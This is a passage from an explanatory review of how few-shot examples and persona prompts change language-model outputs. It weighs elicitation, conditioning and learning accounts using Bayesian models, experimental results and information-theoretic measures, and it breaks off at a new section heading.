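# Few-shot examples and persona prompts in language models: drawing out latent ability or shifting the output distribution

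## What a prompt changes, and the rival accounts

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and on its prompt, which is the text it continues. A new prompt can change how often the model answers correctly without changing the weights. Much of the research has focused on two kinds of prompt. Few-shot examples are solved cases placed in the prompt before the question; a prompt without them is called zero-shot. A persona prompt gives the model a role or identity, such as an expert or a child. In-context learning is the usual name for any change in behaviour that comes from material in the prompt while the weights stay fixed, whether or not that change is actually learning.

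Researchers explain these effects in three ways. On the elicitation account, a prompt improves performance by drawing out a latent ability, meaning something the model can do with its present weights under some input but does not do by default. On the conditioning account, a prompt makes the model continue the kind of text the prompt suggests, whether that text is better or worse. On the learning account, the model acquires from the prompt a mapping or rule it did not have before. Which account is right affects how testers should interpret a poor score under one prompt. If the elicitation account is right, the model may have considerable ability that the score does not show, whereas on the conditioning account the score may only reflect the kind of writer the prompt led the model to imitate.

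### From predicted words to answers

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, put the model's task as a question. Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), which token is likely to come next, if the sequence comes from the same source as the training text? The model's reply is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. An answer y made up of tokens y₁ … y_T, following an input x, therefore has the probability

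P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁).

A model's output distribution assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the input. Because the model samples from this distribution at random, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a post-trained model by training it further to act as an assistant, often using ratings of its answers. Products also commonly add a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's words. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) writes the resulting distribution over responses y as π_θ(y | x, c), where θ stands for the weights, x for the user's question and c for the system prompt. Training changes θ, while prompting changes only x or c. The paper defines a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses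 and distinguishes it from the system prompt that requests it. This distinction is useful because a model may not adopt the role it is given.

A base model might be given only a question from school physics, such as "A heavy ball and a light ball fall from the same height in a vacuum. Which lands first?" (They land together.) Nothing in the prompt identifies the source of the question. The next line might be the correct answer if the source is a textbook, another question if it is an exam paper, or a confident claim that the heavy ball lands first if it is a forum. The model gives each of these continuations some probability.

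A few-shot version puts two solved cases first, say "Question: Does ice float on water? Answer: Yes" and "Question: Does sound travel through a vacuum? Answer: No", then asks about the balls in the same format and leaves the answer blank. The model is now likely to continue with a short answer rather than another exam question. A persona version replaces the solved cases with "You are a physics expert" or, for a base model, a line of scene-setting such as "A professor of physics replied as follows". Neither addition mentions falling bodies, so if either raises the share of correct answers, the fact about the balls must have come from the weights. It remains unclear why the bare question brought out that fact less often.

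### Origins of the three accounts

The dispute began with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, where the model had to answer trivia questions without consulting any document, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as models grew. Brown and colleagues described an outer loop, in which training builds up a broad stock of skills, and an inner loop, in which the model uses those skills while reading a prompt to adapt to the task or recognise it.

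Brown and colleagues knew that adapting to a task differs from recognising one. They explained in a footnote that their terms were meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. In discussing the work's limitations, they described a spectrum from training text that contains exactly the same kind of demonstration, through a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, to an entirely new skill. They guessed that unscrambling words and using invented words sat near the new end, and held that translation must come from training. TriviaQA can hardly sit near the new end either, since solved questions about other subjects do not contain the answer to the question being asked.

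Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3*, an early collection of the model's creative writing, is less careful and speaks of writing prompts to "teach" the model and of learning at runtime. This is the popular form of the learning account, and it remains current. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an inner loop in which the model uses the examples to adapt its internal representations to a specific task. As The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* recounts, studies of small transformers (the network design behind these models) also suggested a candidate mechanism, in which a network carries out something like gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting a model to data, on the examples in its input without changing its weights.

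Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, objected to the title of the GPT-3 paper. They argued that examples often help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned rather than teach it a new one. They tested French-to-English translation and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. On the larger of two GPT-3 models, the original prompt scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A template with no examples, consisting of "French:", the sentence and then "English:", scored 33.3. A template that introduced a "masterful French translator", an early persona prompt, scored 32.9. Adding one example to the "French:" template lowered its score to 27.6, because the model sometimes treated the example as an earlier part of a continuing story.

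This is thin support for a general claim, because it covers only one task, on which Brown and colleagues had already conceded the point. On the smaller model, the colon template scored lower than ten examples (23.5 against 25.1). Brown and colleagues had also reported 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any zero-shot score, and Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun that condition. Still, it is hard to believe that ten sentence pairs taught the larger model French when two language names and a pair of colons did better. Reynolds and McDonell also found that the original zero-shot prompt often failed because the model wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores, like a blank to fill in, instead of attempting a translation. They predicted that the zero-shot and 64-shot results would be close if such failures were left out of the score. Checking that prediction would be a real test of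 the elicitation account, but they did not do it.

The elicitation account has since spread well beyond prompting. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites recent work as showing that base models already have strong capabilities and that post-training adds little.

Reynolds and McDonell also supplied the main premise of the conditioning account. They pointed out that a language model's output distribution covers the ways any person might continue a prompt, not just one particular person. A good prompt must therefore exclude the unwanted authors as well as admit the wanted one. They later wrote *Role-Play with Large Language Models* with Murray Shanahan, developing the idea for dialogue. The paper takes its vocabulary from "Simulators", a September 2022 forum essay by a writer who uses the name janus. The model together with its sampling procedure is a simulator, and the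 characters in its text are simulacra, which exist only while the simulator runs.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions, in which a player asks a model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and stick to it. A model need not pick one. It produces replies that fit the earlier replies, and if the player regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, a model does not commit to one character at the start of a conversation. Many characters remain possible, and each new line of text rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues explain errors similarly. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final names France as world champions, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018. More generally, training on prediction rewards a model for matching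 what people wrote, including their mistakes.

Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models and allow that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after post-training. Others have extended the argument to post-trained models. *LLM Persona Unlearning* summarises the "persona selection model" of Marks and colleagues (2026), in which post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from a larger set and refines it.

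### What the accounts actually disagree about

Every prompt shifts the output distribution, P(y | x), because that distribution depends on the prompt x. This is true whether the prompt draws out latent ability or teaches the model a new rule from fifty examples, so conditioning alone doesn't explain how a prompt works. The conditioning account competes with the others only if it also claims that the prompt shifts the output towards the kind of text it resembles, and that performance can get no better than such text tends to be. The elicitation account holds that the prompt makes clear what to do, or gives the model access to the means of doing it, and that performance is limited by what the weights support. On the learning account, the limit is higher because the prompt contributes information of its own.

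Even so, the accounts overlap. Shanahan and colleagues grant that the simulator has at least the combined capacities of all its characters. If one of those characters is a competent physicist, then conditioning on that character is a way to elicit the model's ability in physics. Conditioning would also explain why the ability went unused without the prompt, since much of the text in which people discuss falling balls is not by physicists. This explanation is somewhat weaker for a post-trained model, whose default character is already a knowledgeable assistant.

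Some findings fit both accounts equally well. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) gave several models a prompt that began "You are the most creative person". Originality rose a great deal in Grok 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much less in the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. The paper concludes that the persona reveals latent creative capacity in models capable of role-play. That may be right, but a stronger model would also be better at imitating a creative person, which is enough to explain the result under the conditioning account.

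Whether a prompt elicits an ability or teaches a new one depends partly on how the terms are defined. Sewon Min, who has studied what examples contribute, told The Gradient that if learning means obtaining a new intrinsic ability, it has to involve gradient updates, which change the model's weights. On that view, prompts cannot teach a model anything, by definition. Similarly, if the capacity to infer a rule from examples is described as a latent ability, all learning from a prompt counts as elicitation. A Stanford AI Lab post treats examples as evidence about a concept the model already has, but allows for new tasks that combine old parts, such as a familiar classification with its labels permuted.

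It is more useful to distinguish task recognition, in which the model identifies a familiar task from the appearance of the examples, from task learning, in which it uses the examples to learn a new mapping from inputs to answers. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the mapping while keeping the examples' appearance the same, then checking whether the model's answers follow the new mapping.

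Prompts can also change how much computation goes into an answer. Reynolds and McDonell noted that when the first token has to be the answer, the model has only a single pass through the network to work it out. Text written before the answer can hold intermediate work, so they recommended openings such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". One of their examples uses that opening to ask for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x·x. GPT-3 wrote out steps but arrived at 27 instead of 81. The prompt drew out text in the form of a worked solution, but not the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

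### Typical answers, best answers and what the weights support

Much confusion comes from treating three quantities as one. The first is the typical answer, which tests measure by the probability p that a single attempt is correct. The second is the best answer in many attempts. Researchers report this as pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a single problem with independent tries, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The third is what the model could do with the same weights and a different input, which nobody observes directly.

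Some invented figures show how far these can diverge. Suppose the bare question about the balls gets a correct answer 30% of the time and the expert version 90% of the time. With twenty attempts, the bare question already yields at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%, so the expert role can add almost nothing. The role has made an answer common that was already available. This is weak evidence of latent ability, however, because the question has only three possible answers, and a model that guessed among them at random would also succeed at least once in twenty attempts about 99.97% of the time. High pass@k is evidence of ability only where a lucky guess is improbable, as with a long proof or a working program.

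What the weights support is even harder to define. The highest p that any prompt achieves is too loose a measure, because a prompt that states the answer achieves a high p with almost any model. The definition has to exclude prompts that supply what the model lacks, and much of the dispute between the elicitation and learning accounts is over which prompts those are. A model's failure does not settle what its weights support either. In arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), a post on how wording affects the model's fiction, Arram Sabeti observed that when GPT-3 fails at a task, this proves only that the prompt did not work. This is a sound warning to testers, but treating it as a principle makes the claim of latent ability impossible to refute, since there is always another prompt to try.

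Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) encounter the same problem in fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They note that a latent capability and an absent one may look identical in zero-shot behaviour. They propose measuring how much predictive information the training adds to the weights. For each training example, they take the model's loss (how badly it predicted the correct answer) when it first sees the example and subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. They then sum the differences. They also distinguish between early gains that come from learning the required format and gains in capability.

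Their measure applies to changes in weights and does not transfer directly to prompts, but the underlying idea does. The two-word phrase "physics expert" cannot contain much physics, so nearly all of any improvement it brings must come from the weights. Fifty solved cases can contain a rule, so more of the improvement they bring may come from the prompt itself.

### What each account predicts

The table shows each account in its pure form, which few researchers hold without qualification. "Wrong labels" are incorrect answers in examples of a classification task, such as a glowing film review marked "negative". "Flawed examples" show the right task done badly, with careless reasoning or faulty code.

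| Case | Elicitation account | Conditioning account | Learning account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Little harm, so long as the examples still show which task to do | Harm to the extent that the labels suggest a careless or perverse author | Random labels remove the benefit; consistently swapped labels produce swapped answers |
| Unfamiliar tasks | No gain, unless the task combines familiar parts | Imitation of the surface pattern, correct only where similar patterns occurred in training | Accuracy climbs as examples accumulate, even for a new mapping |
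| Flawed examples | Small loss, since the task is clear and the ability intact | The same flaws recur in the answers, even where the model could do better | Only flaws regular enough to pass for part of the rule recur |
| Expert roles | Gain where ability lies unused, none where the default already uses it | Expert manner; higher accuracy only if text of that kind was more accurate in training | No gain beyond any information that the role description contains |
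| Novice roles | Ability intact, and no loss if the task stays clear | Lower accuracy, with the kinds of error that novices make | No systematic effect |
| Abilities absent from training | No prompt helps | Fluent imitation without the substance | Sufficient examples can supply a rule simple enough to infer |

The learning account explains little about roles, because a role contains no solved cases, and its supporters mostly do not claim otherwise. The elicitation and conditioning accounts conflict most directly over novice roles and flawed examples. In both cases, the model has the ability and a clear statement of the task, yet the conditioning account predicts poor work. A defender of elicitation can answer that a novice role is in effect an instruction to hold back, and that following it is also an ability. That is a fair reply for a post-trained model, which has been trained to follow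 instructions. It is much less convincing for flawed examples, because nobody has asked for mistakes.

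## Theory: the prompt as evidence about a hidden task or speaker

The predictions in the table cover only whether a role helps and whether accuracy rises. To predict how much a prompt should help, and after how many examples, we need a model of how the prompt changes the output distribution. The best-developed model is Bayesian. It treats the prompt as evidence about something the text never states, such as which task the examples belong to or what kind of person is writing, and the answer as a prediction based on that evidence.

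### Inferring the concept behind the examples

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to explain in-context learning this way. It starts from the fact that ordinary documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Because the kind of document stays the same from one sentence to the next, a network will predict the text better if it takes that kind into account.

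Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. In their idealised training set, every document has a concept c, which occurs with prior probability P(c). (Here c no longer stands for a system prompt.) The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that emits tokens as it moves between unseen states.

Let S be a set of N solved examples, x a new question and y a possible answer. The law of total probability gives

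P(y | S, x) = Σ_c P(y | S, x, c) · P(c | S, x).

Each concept supplies its own forecast of the answer, and the forecast counts in proportion to the probability of that concept given the prompt. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, to allow for a continuous range of concepts.) Bayes' rule then supplies the weights:

P(c | S, x) ∝ P(S, x | c) · P(c).

A concept gains weight if it was common in training and if it makes the prompt probable. Xie and colleagues give the example "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The text should continue with "Polish" if it is about nationalities, but might continue with "a physicist" if it is about occupations. "German" and "Indian" would be improbable endings in a text about occupations, so that concept loses weight with each example. GPT-3 does give "Polish" the highest probability.

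To see how quickly this happens, let c* be the concept that really generated the examples and compare any rival c with it:

P(c | S, x) / P(c* | S, x) = [P(c) / P(c*)] · exp(N · r(c)), where r(c) = (1/N) · log [P(S, x | c) / P(S, x | c*)].

If r(c) converges to a negative number, the rival's share shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Suppose a rival starts out 81 times as probable as the right concept, and each example is three times as probable under the right concept as under the rival. After four examples the two are equally probable, and after eight the right concept is 81 times as probable as the rival. Once every rival's share is negligible, the sum reduces to the forecast of c* alone.

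Few-shot prompts don't look like documents. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are improbable and could mislead the inference. Most of Xie and colleagues' proof deals with this problem. They show that the most probable answer converges on the correct one if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the error from the joins. For an example of k tokens, the condition is that the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the right concept and each rival, summed over those tokens, exceeds a fixed error term. Every token counts towards that sum, including those in the question, so longer examples help, and an example with a wrong label can still be good evidence about the task. Even where the condition fails, the excess error falls roughly as 1/k.

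The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in training. This matters for the dispute between the elicitation and learning accounts, because a theory of task recognition that assumes the task is familiar can't be evidence that models never learn a new one.

Xie and colleagues tested the assumption on a small scale. They generated a dataset called GINC, with five concepts and 1,000 documents containing about 10 million tokens, and trained transformers and LSTMs (an older network design) on it. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to 64, and with their length. It did not rise when the training data contained only one concept, when tokens followed one another at random (although this data included every possible transition), or when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. The elicitation account predicts the last result, but training on only five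 concepts does little to encourage a network to learn a general method for inferring new ones. Experiments that train small transformers on synthetic functions address this more directly because they vary the number of training tasks.

Some of the GINC results go beyond the theory. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted ordinary text equally well, but the 16-layer model was more accurate on few-shot prompts (84.7% against 81.2%). Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In one version of the data, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, but recovered with more. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure interfered at first. Similarly, in Reynolds and McDonell's translation test, adding a single example lowered the score.

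### Prior odds and accumulating evidence

Xie and colleagues' theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many examples. For the stretch before that, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive a formula and fit it to real models. They simplify the problem to a target concept c and its complement c′, meaning everything else. The odds o are the probability of c divided by the probability of c′, and

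P(c | prompt) = σ(log o), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

By Bayes' rule, the log odds equal a prior term, which does not depend on the examples, plus an evidence term. If every example fits the target, an ideal Bayesian's evidence term grows in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier studies had found that language models gain less from each additional example, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by N^(−α), which makes the term γN^(1−α), where γ sets how much weight the examples get.

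They also study activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the network's internal activations to push its output towards some trait. If the network represents the trait along a single direction, adding the vector at strength m moves the log odds by a·m whatever the prompt says. That is equivalent to changing the prior. With b for the original prior log odds, the whole model is

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

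(One intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite sign inside σ, which would make supporting examples lower the probability. The definition of the odds and the final formula agree with each other.)

This example compares two priors, using invented numbers to show the shape of the curve. With m = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of the number of examples.

| Examples | Log odds with b = −4 | Probability of target | Log odds with b = −2 | Probability of target |
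|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

With b = −4, the first four examples appear to have little effect, and a tester who stopped there might conclude that the model could not do the task. Raising b to −2 moves the halfway point from 16 examples to 4. Bigelow and colleagues change the prior by steering, but a line such as "You are a physics expert" could have the same effect, since it adds a fixed amount of evidence before any examples. If that line added two units of log odds, the model in this illustration would need twelve fewer examples to reach the halfway point.

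The data come mostly from tests of personality and opinion. One set has 1,000 questions about moral nihilism, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. A nihilist would answer yes to half of them and no to the rest, so a model that always answered yes would match the nihilist only half the time. Post-training suppresses nihilist answers, which makes the prior low. Bigelow and colleagues put up to 128 questions with nihilist answers in the prompt, then measured the probability of the nihilist answer to a new question. They did the same for four other personas, including psychopathy and narcissism.

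For each persona and model, the researchers had 725 data points with which to fit four parameters, from 25 example counts at each of 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly left out a block of adjacent steering strengths, fitted the formula to the remaining data and predicted the missing values. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged r = 0.98 across the five personas. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to take on a persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already favour, such as an interest in science.

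A correlation of 0.98 is a little less impressive than it sounds. The missing points differed in steering strength, not in number of examples, so the fit had already used every number of examples at nearby strengths. Many of the points also lie on a plateau near 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve would do well. Predicting the number of examples at which the target overtakes its rival is harder. Setting the log odds to zero gives

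N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)),

and here too the predictions were good, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula does have a limited range. Very strong steering drives the answers towards chance, and in phi-4-mini, another small model, steering had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task unrelated to personas. They rotated the labels in a set of financial sentences, so that "positive", "neutral" and "negative" each stood for something else, and the formula predicted how fast the model would adopt the new labels (r = 0.96). The model needed many more examples to adopt the labels than to adopt a persona. Supporters of elicitation can say this is because the rotated scheme was a hidden concept with a very low prior, while supporters of learning can say the model took longer because it constructed the scheme from the examples. The formula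 fits equally well under either explanation because it describes only how quickly behaviour changes, not where the new rule came from.

### When the hidden concept is a speaker

The concept in the Bayesian sum can be either a task or the person writing. If it is the person writing, the Bayesian model matches Shanahan and colleagues' description of dialogue, in which each new line of text rules out some of the possible characters.

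Suppose that training contained two kinds of writer on physics: experts, who are right 90% of the time, and everyone else, who are right 50% of the time. If q is the probability that the writer is an expert, given the prompt, a sampled answer is right with probability

0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q.

A bare question that leaves q at 10% gives 54% accuracy. An expert role that raises q to 80% gives 82%, and one that raises it to 98% gives 89.2%. Accuracy cannot exceed 90%, because the experts are right only 90% of the time.

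How much a role helps therefore depends on the model's default. If the default is already a well-informed assistant, with q at 98%, a perfect expert role can add only 0.8 points. A novice role can do far more harm, because lowering q from 98% to 10% subtracts 35 points. On this theory, a base model and a post-trained model could respond quite differently to the same statement of expertise in a prompt. Benchmark trials of personas can check this, but a null result on a post-trained assistant would not refute the theory.

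The example also assumes that a role such as "physics expert" leads the model to text by actual experts. The effect on accuracy depends on how accurate the text that followed such phrases in training was, and many people who claim expertise lack it. If self-described experts were right only 60% of the time, raising q from 10% to 98% would increase accuracy from 51% to just under 60%, however authoritative the answers sounded.

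The 90% ceiling holds if the software samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, but it may not hold if the software always picks the most probable answer, which is the case Xie and colleagues' theorem covers. If the experts all know the same 90% of the subject, the ceiling is still 90%. If each expert instead errs at random on one question in ten, the right answer is still the most common one on every question, and a model that always picked it could reach 100%. Imitating fallible people therefore does not necessarily limit a model to their level, which is a problem for the conditioning account in its pure form.

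Few-shot examples can be evidence about both the task t and the speaker s. The full sum then runs over pairs of the two:

P(y | S, x) = Σ_t Σ_s P(y | x, t, s) · P(t, s | S, x).

In both the elicitation and conditioning accounts, examples identify the task. The accounts differ on whether P(y | x, t, s) still depends much on the speaker s once the task t is clear. Bayes' rule can't settle this, because it applies to whatever hidden variables the network tracks.

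### Testing whether models update as Bayesians

Many models produce S-shaped curves, so a good fit does not show that language models follow Bayes' rule. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for the martingale property, which any Bayesian forecaster must have when the order of the data is irrelevant.

Imagine a forecaster who has watched 50 flips of a biased coin and puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 30%. The forecast for the flip after that should also be 30%, as should the forecast for the hundredth, since no new information has come in. If the forecaster now invents the missing flips, drawing each one from the latest forecast, any single invented run may push later forecasts up or down. Averaged over many such runs, the forecast should stay at 30%. In symbols, for data Z₁ … Zₙ and any k,

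P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ).

Falck and colleagues describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 outcomes and uses the completed data to decide whether to stop early. If filling in the outcomes changes the average forecast, the model has created evidence without any new data, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination". The forecast could also depend on which missing outcome the model filled in first, even though the order of patients in a trial is irrelevant.

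The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. They deviated more often when they generated 100 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. A separate check measured how fast uncertainty shrank as data accumulated. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

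Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The failures on long runs are the weakest part of their case. As they explain, if a model has even a small chance p of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p at 1%, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100, so a model could update properly nearly all the time and still fail. The bell-curve failures came on runs of only 50 steps and are harder to dismiss. All these models are now old, and Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at the coin task.

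The usual reply is that models may be Bayesian on average but not on each occasion. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 sampled prompts and acknowledge that it fits the averages better than the raw data. They compare this to findings in psychology that individuals reason poorly, while the average of many people's answers, or of one person's repeated answers, comes close to the ideal.

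In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that a model whose answer changes with the order of the examples can't be an exact Bayesian, and they measure how far it falls short. Their measure is the model's extra surprise at the next observation, in bits, relative to an ideal Bayesian forecast. They prove that the average extra surprise from using one ordering has two parts. The first is the extra surprise that would remain if the model's forecasts were averaged over all orderings, and the second is a penalty, never negative, for relying on just one.

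After 256 symbols in sequences of 0s and 1s, the total loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. Both are small compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair coin flip, although the scored forecasts were blended with 1% pure guessing to rule out extreme errors. With few observations, the models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies in the data. Loss was higher on harder problems, such as continuing a numerical pattern with two input variables, where Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.669 bits after 25 cases and 0.318 after 100.

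This evidence supports a looser claim than the one Falck and colleagues rejected. It also comes largely from symbols and numbers, where the ideal forecast is easy to calculate, whereas nobody can calculate it for a question about physics. A single prompt also presents its examples in only one order, and experiments on GINC show how much that order can matter. Still, the accounts in dispute require only that prompts shift weight among possibilities according to the evidence, not that models perform exact Bayesian updating, and the support for this looser claim is fairly good.

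### What a prompt cannot add

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, so a concept whose prior probability is zero still has zero probability after any number of examples. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) analyse prompting as conditioning a Bayesian predictor and conclude that prompting has fundamental limits, which only changes to the weights can overcome.

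The transformer's design may also limit what a prompt can do. Theorists usually study these limits through prefix-tuning, which trains a set of vectors placed before the input while keeping the network's weights fixed. The vectors need not correspond to words, so an ordinary prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue that such methods cannot learn tasks that require new attention patterns.

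Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. At each position, the network gives every visible token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

A prefix adds terms to the sum in the denominator, which reduces the weights of the other tokens. It does not change the ratio between any two of those weights, wⱼ / wₗ = exp(sⱼ − sₗ), because that ratio does not depend on the prefix. If two words in a question have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a prefix takes half the total, their weights become 0.3 and 0.2, which is the same ratio. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov et al.) concludes that a prefix leaves the relative attention over the content unchanged and can only bias the output. It also shows that prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, even with the same number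 of trainable parameters.

This theorem is the nearest thing to a proof of the elicitation account, but the ratio is fixed only for given scores within a single layer. Once a prefix changes one layer's output, the next layer receives different inputs and may compute different scores. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the attention limit, reporting experiments in which prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and more so as they got longer. It attributes this to longer prefixes taking a larger share of the total weight. That is compatible with fixed ratios among the other tokens, so the experiments and the theorem conflict less than they seem to. The experiments also suggest that the limit is not why prefix-tuning performs badly in practice, since it performed badly even where attention had changed.

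The same three researchers later proved what looks like the opposite in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024). According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), they showed that a prefix can make a pretrained model approximate any continuous function, and that one attention head is enough. For functions from one sequence to another, the depth the network needs grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

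The word "can" in the title matters because showing that a prefix could turn some networks to any purpose does not show that a particular language model is one of them. The prefixes also consist of freely chosen vectors, while a user has to choose from a finite list of tokens, and the survey notes that nobody has yet explored the case of discrete functions. The two results leave the learning account possible in principle but give little reason to expect it of an ordinary prompt. They also make it more important to know how much a prompt itself contributes, because if a long enough prefix can specify any function, it may supply what the model lacks.

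### Measuring how much information a prompt supplies

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a way to measure this. The hypothesis in their title holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. With access to a model's weights θ, this becomes

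C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ.

The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is how much information the weights contain about the task. If a task is very complex without the model but needs only a short program with it, the weights already contain most of what the task requires. This definition measures prompts, training data and added weights on a single scale, whereas Donoway and colleagues measured the information that fine-tuning adds to the weights.

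No algorithm can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs and measured their performance. Some contained a compressed prompt with solved examples, and others contained fine-tuning data or a small set of extra weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU points. Programs this short worked mostly by prompting.

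It is very unlikely that 545 bytes could teach a network to read word problems and do the arithmetic, so nearly everything the answers needed must have come from the weights. Some of the gain may come from producing answers in the required form, but the learning account explains the result poorly either way. The result does not distinguish elicitation from conditioning, because a prompt that identifies a task could be as short as one that identifies a competent author.

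The measure also helps to distinguish recognising a task from learning one. Picking one task out of 4,096 equally likely ones takes 12 bits. Learning an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of 1,000 invented words takes 1,000 bits, because nothing in training helps to predict the labels. The rotated sentiment labels in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment are harder to classify. The model may never have used that particular scheme before, but choosing it takes under three bits because there are only six ways to match three labels to three meanings.

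A short program that works proves that a model needs little extra information to reach a given score. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the model needs more, just as a failed prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. Higher scores seemed to require much more information. On GSM8K, Olmo3-32B scored 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and far larger programs brought no substantial improvement. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, reached its best score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cannot tell whether such models lacked the ability or whether a better prompt would have brought it out.

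Post-training greatly reduced the information needed. The base version of Olmo3-7B required about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, while in post-trained models anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. In the speaker example, post-training has already moved the default most of the way towards the expert, so there is less left to change with a prompt. But the developers of both models had included training data for GSM8K in post-training, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, so part of the reduction may come from training on that kind of problem.

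## Experiments that give examples wrong or swapped labels

Wrong answers in few-shot examples should do little harm if the model only recognises a familiar task, but should mislead it if it learns the task from the examples. Several groups tested this between 2022 and 2024, mostly on classification tasks, and at first reached opposite conclusions.

### One prompt in four forms

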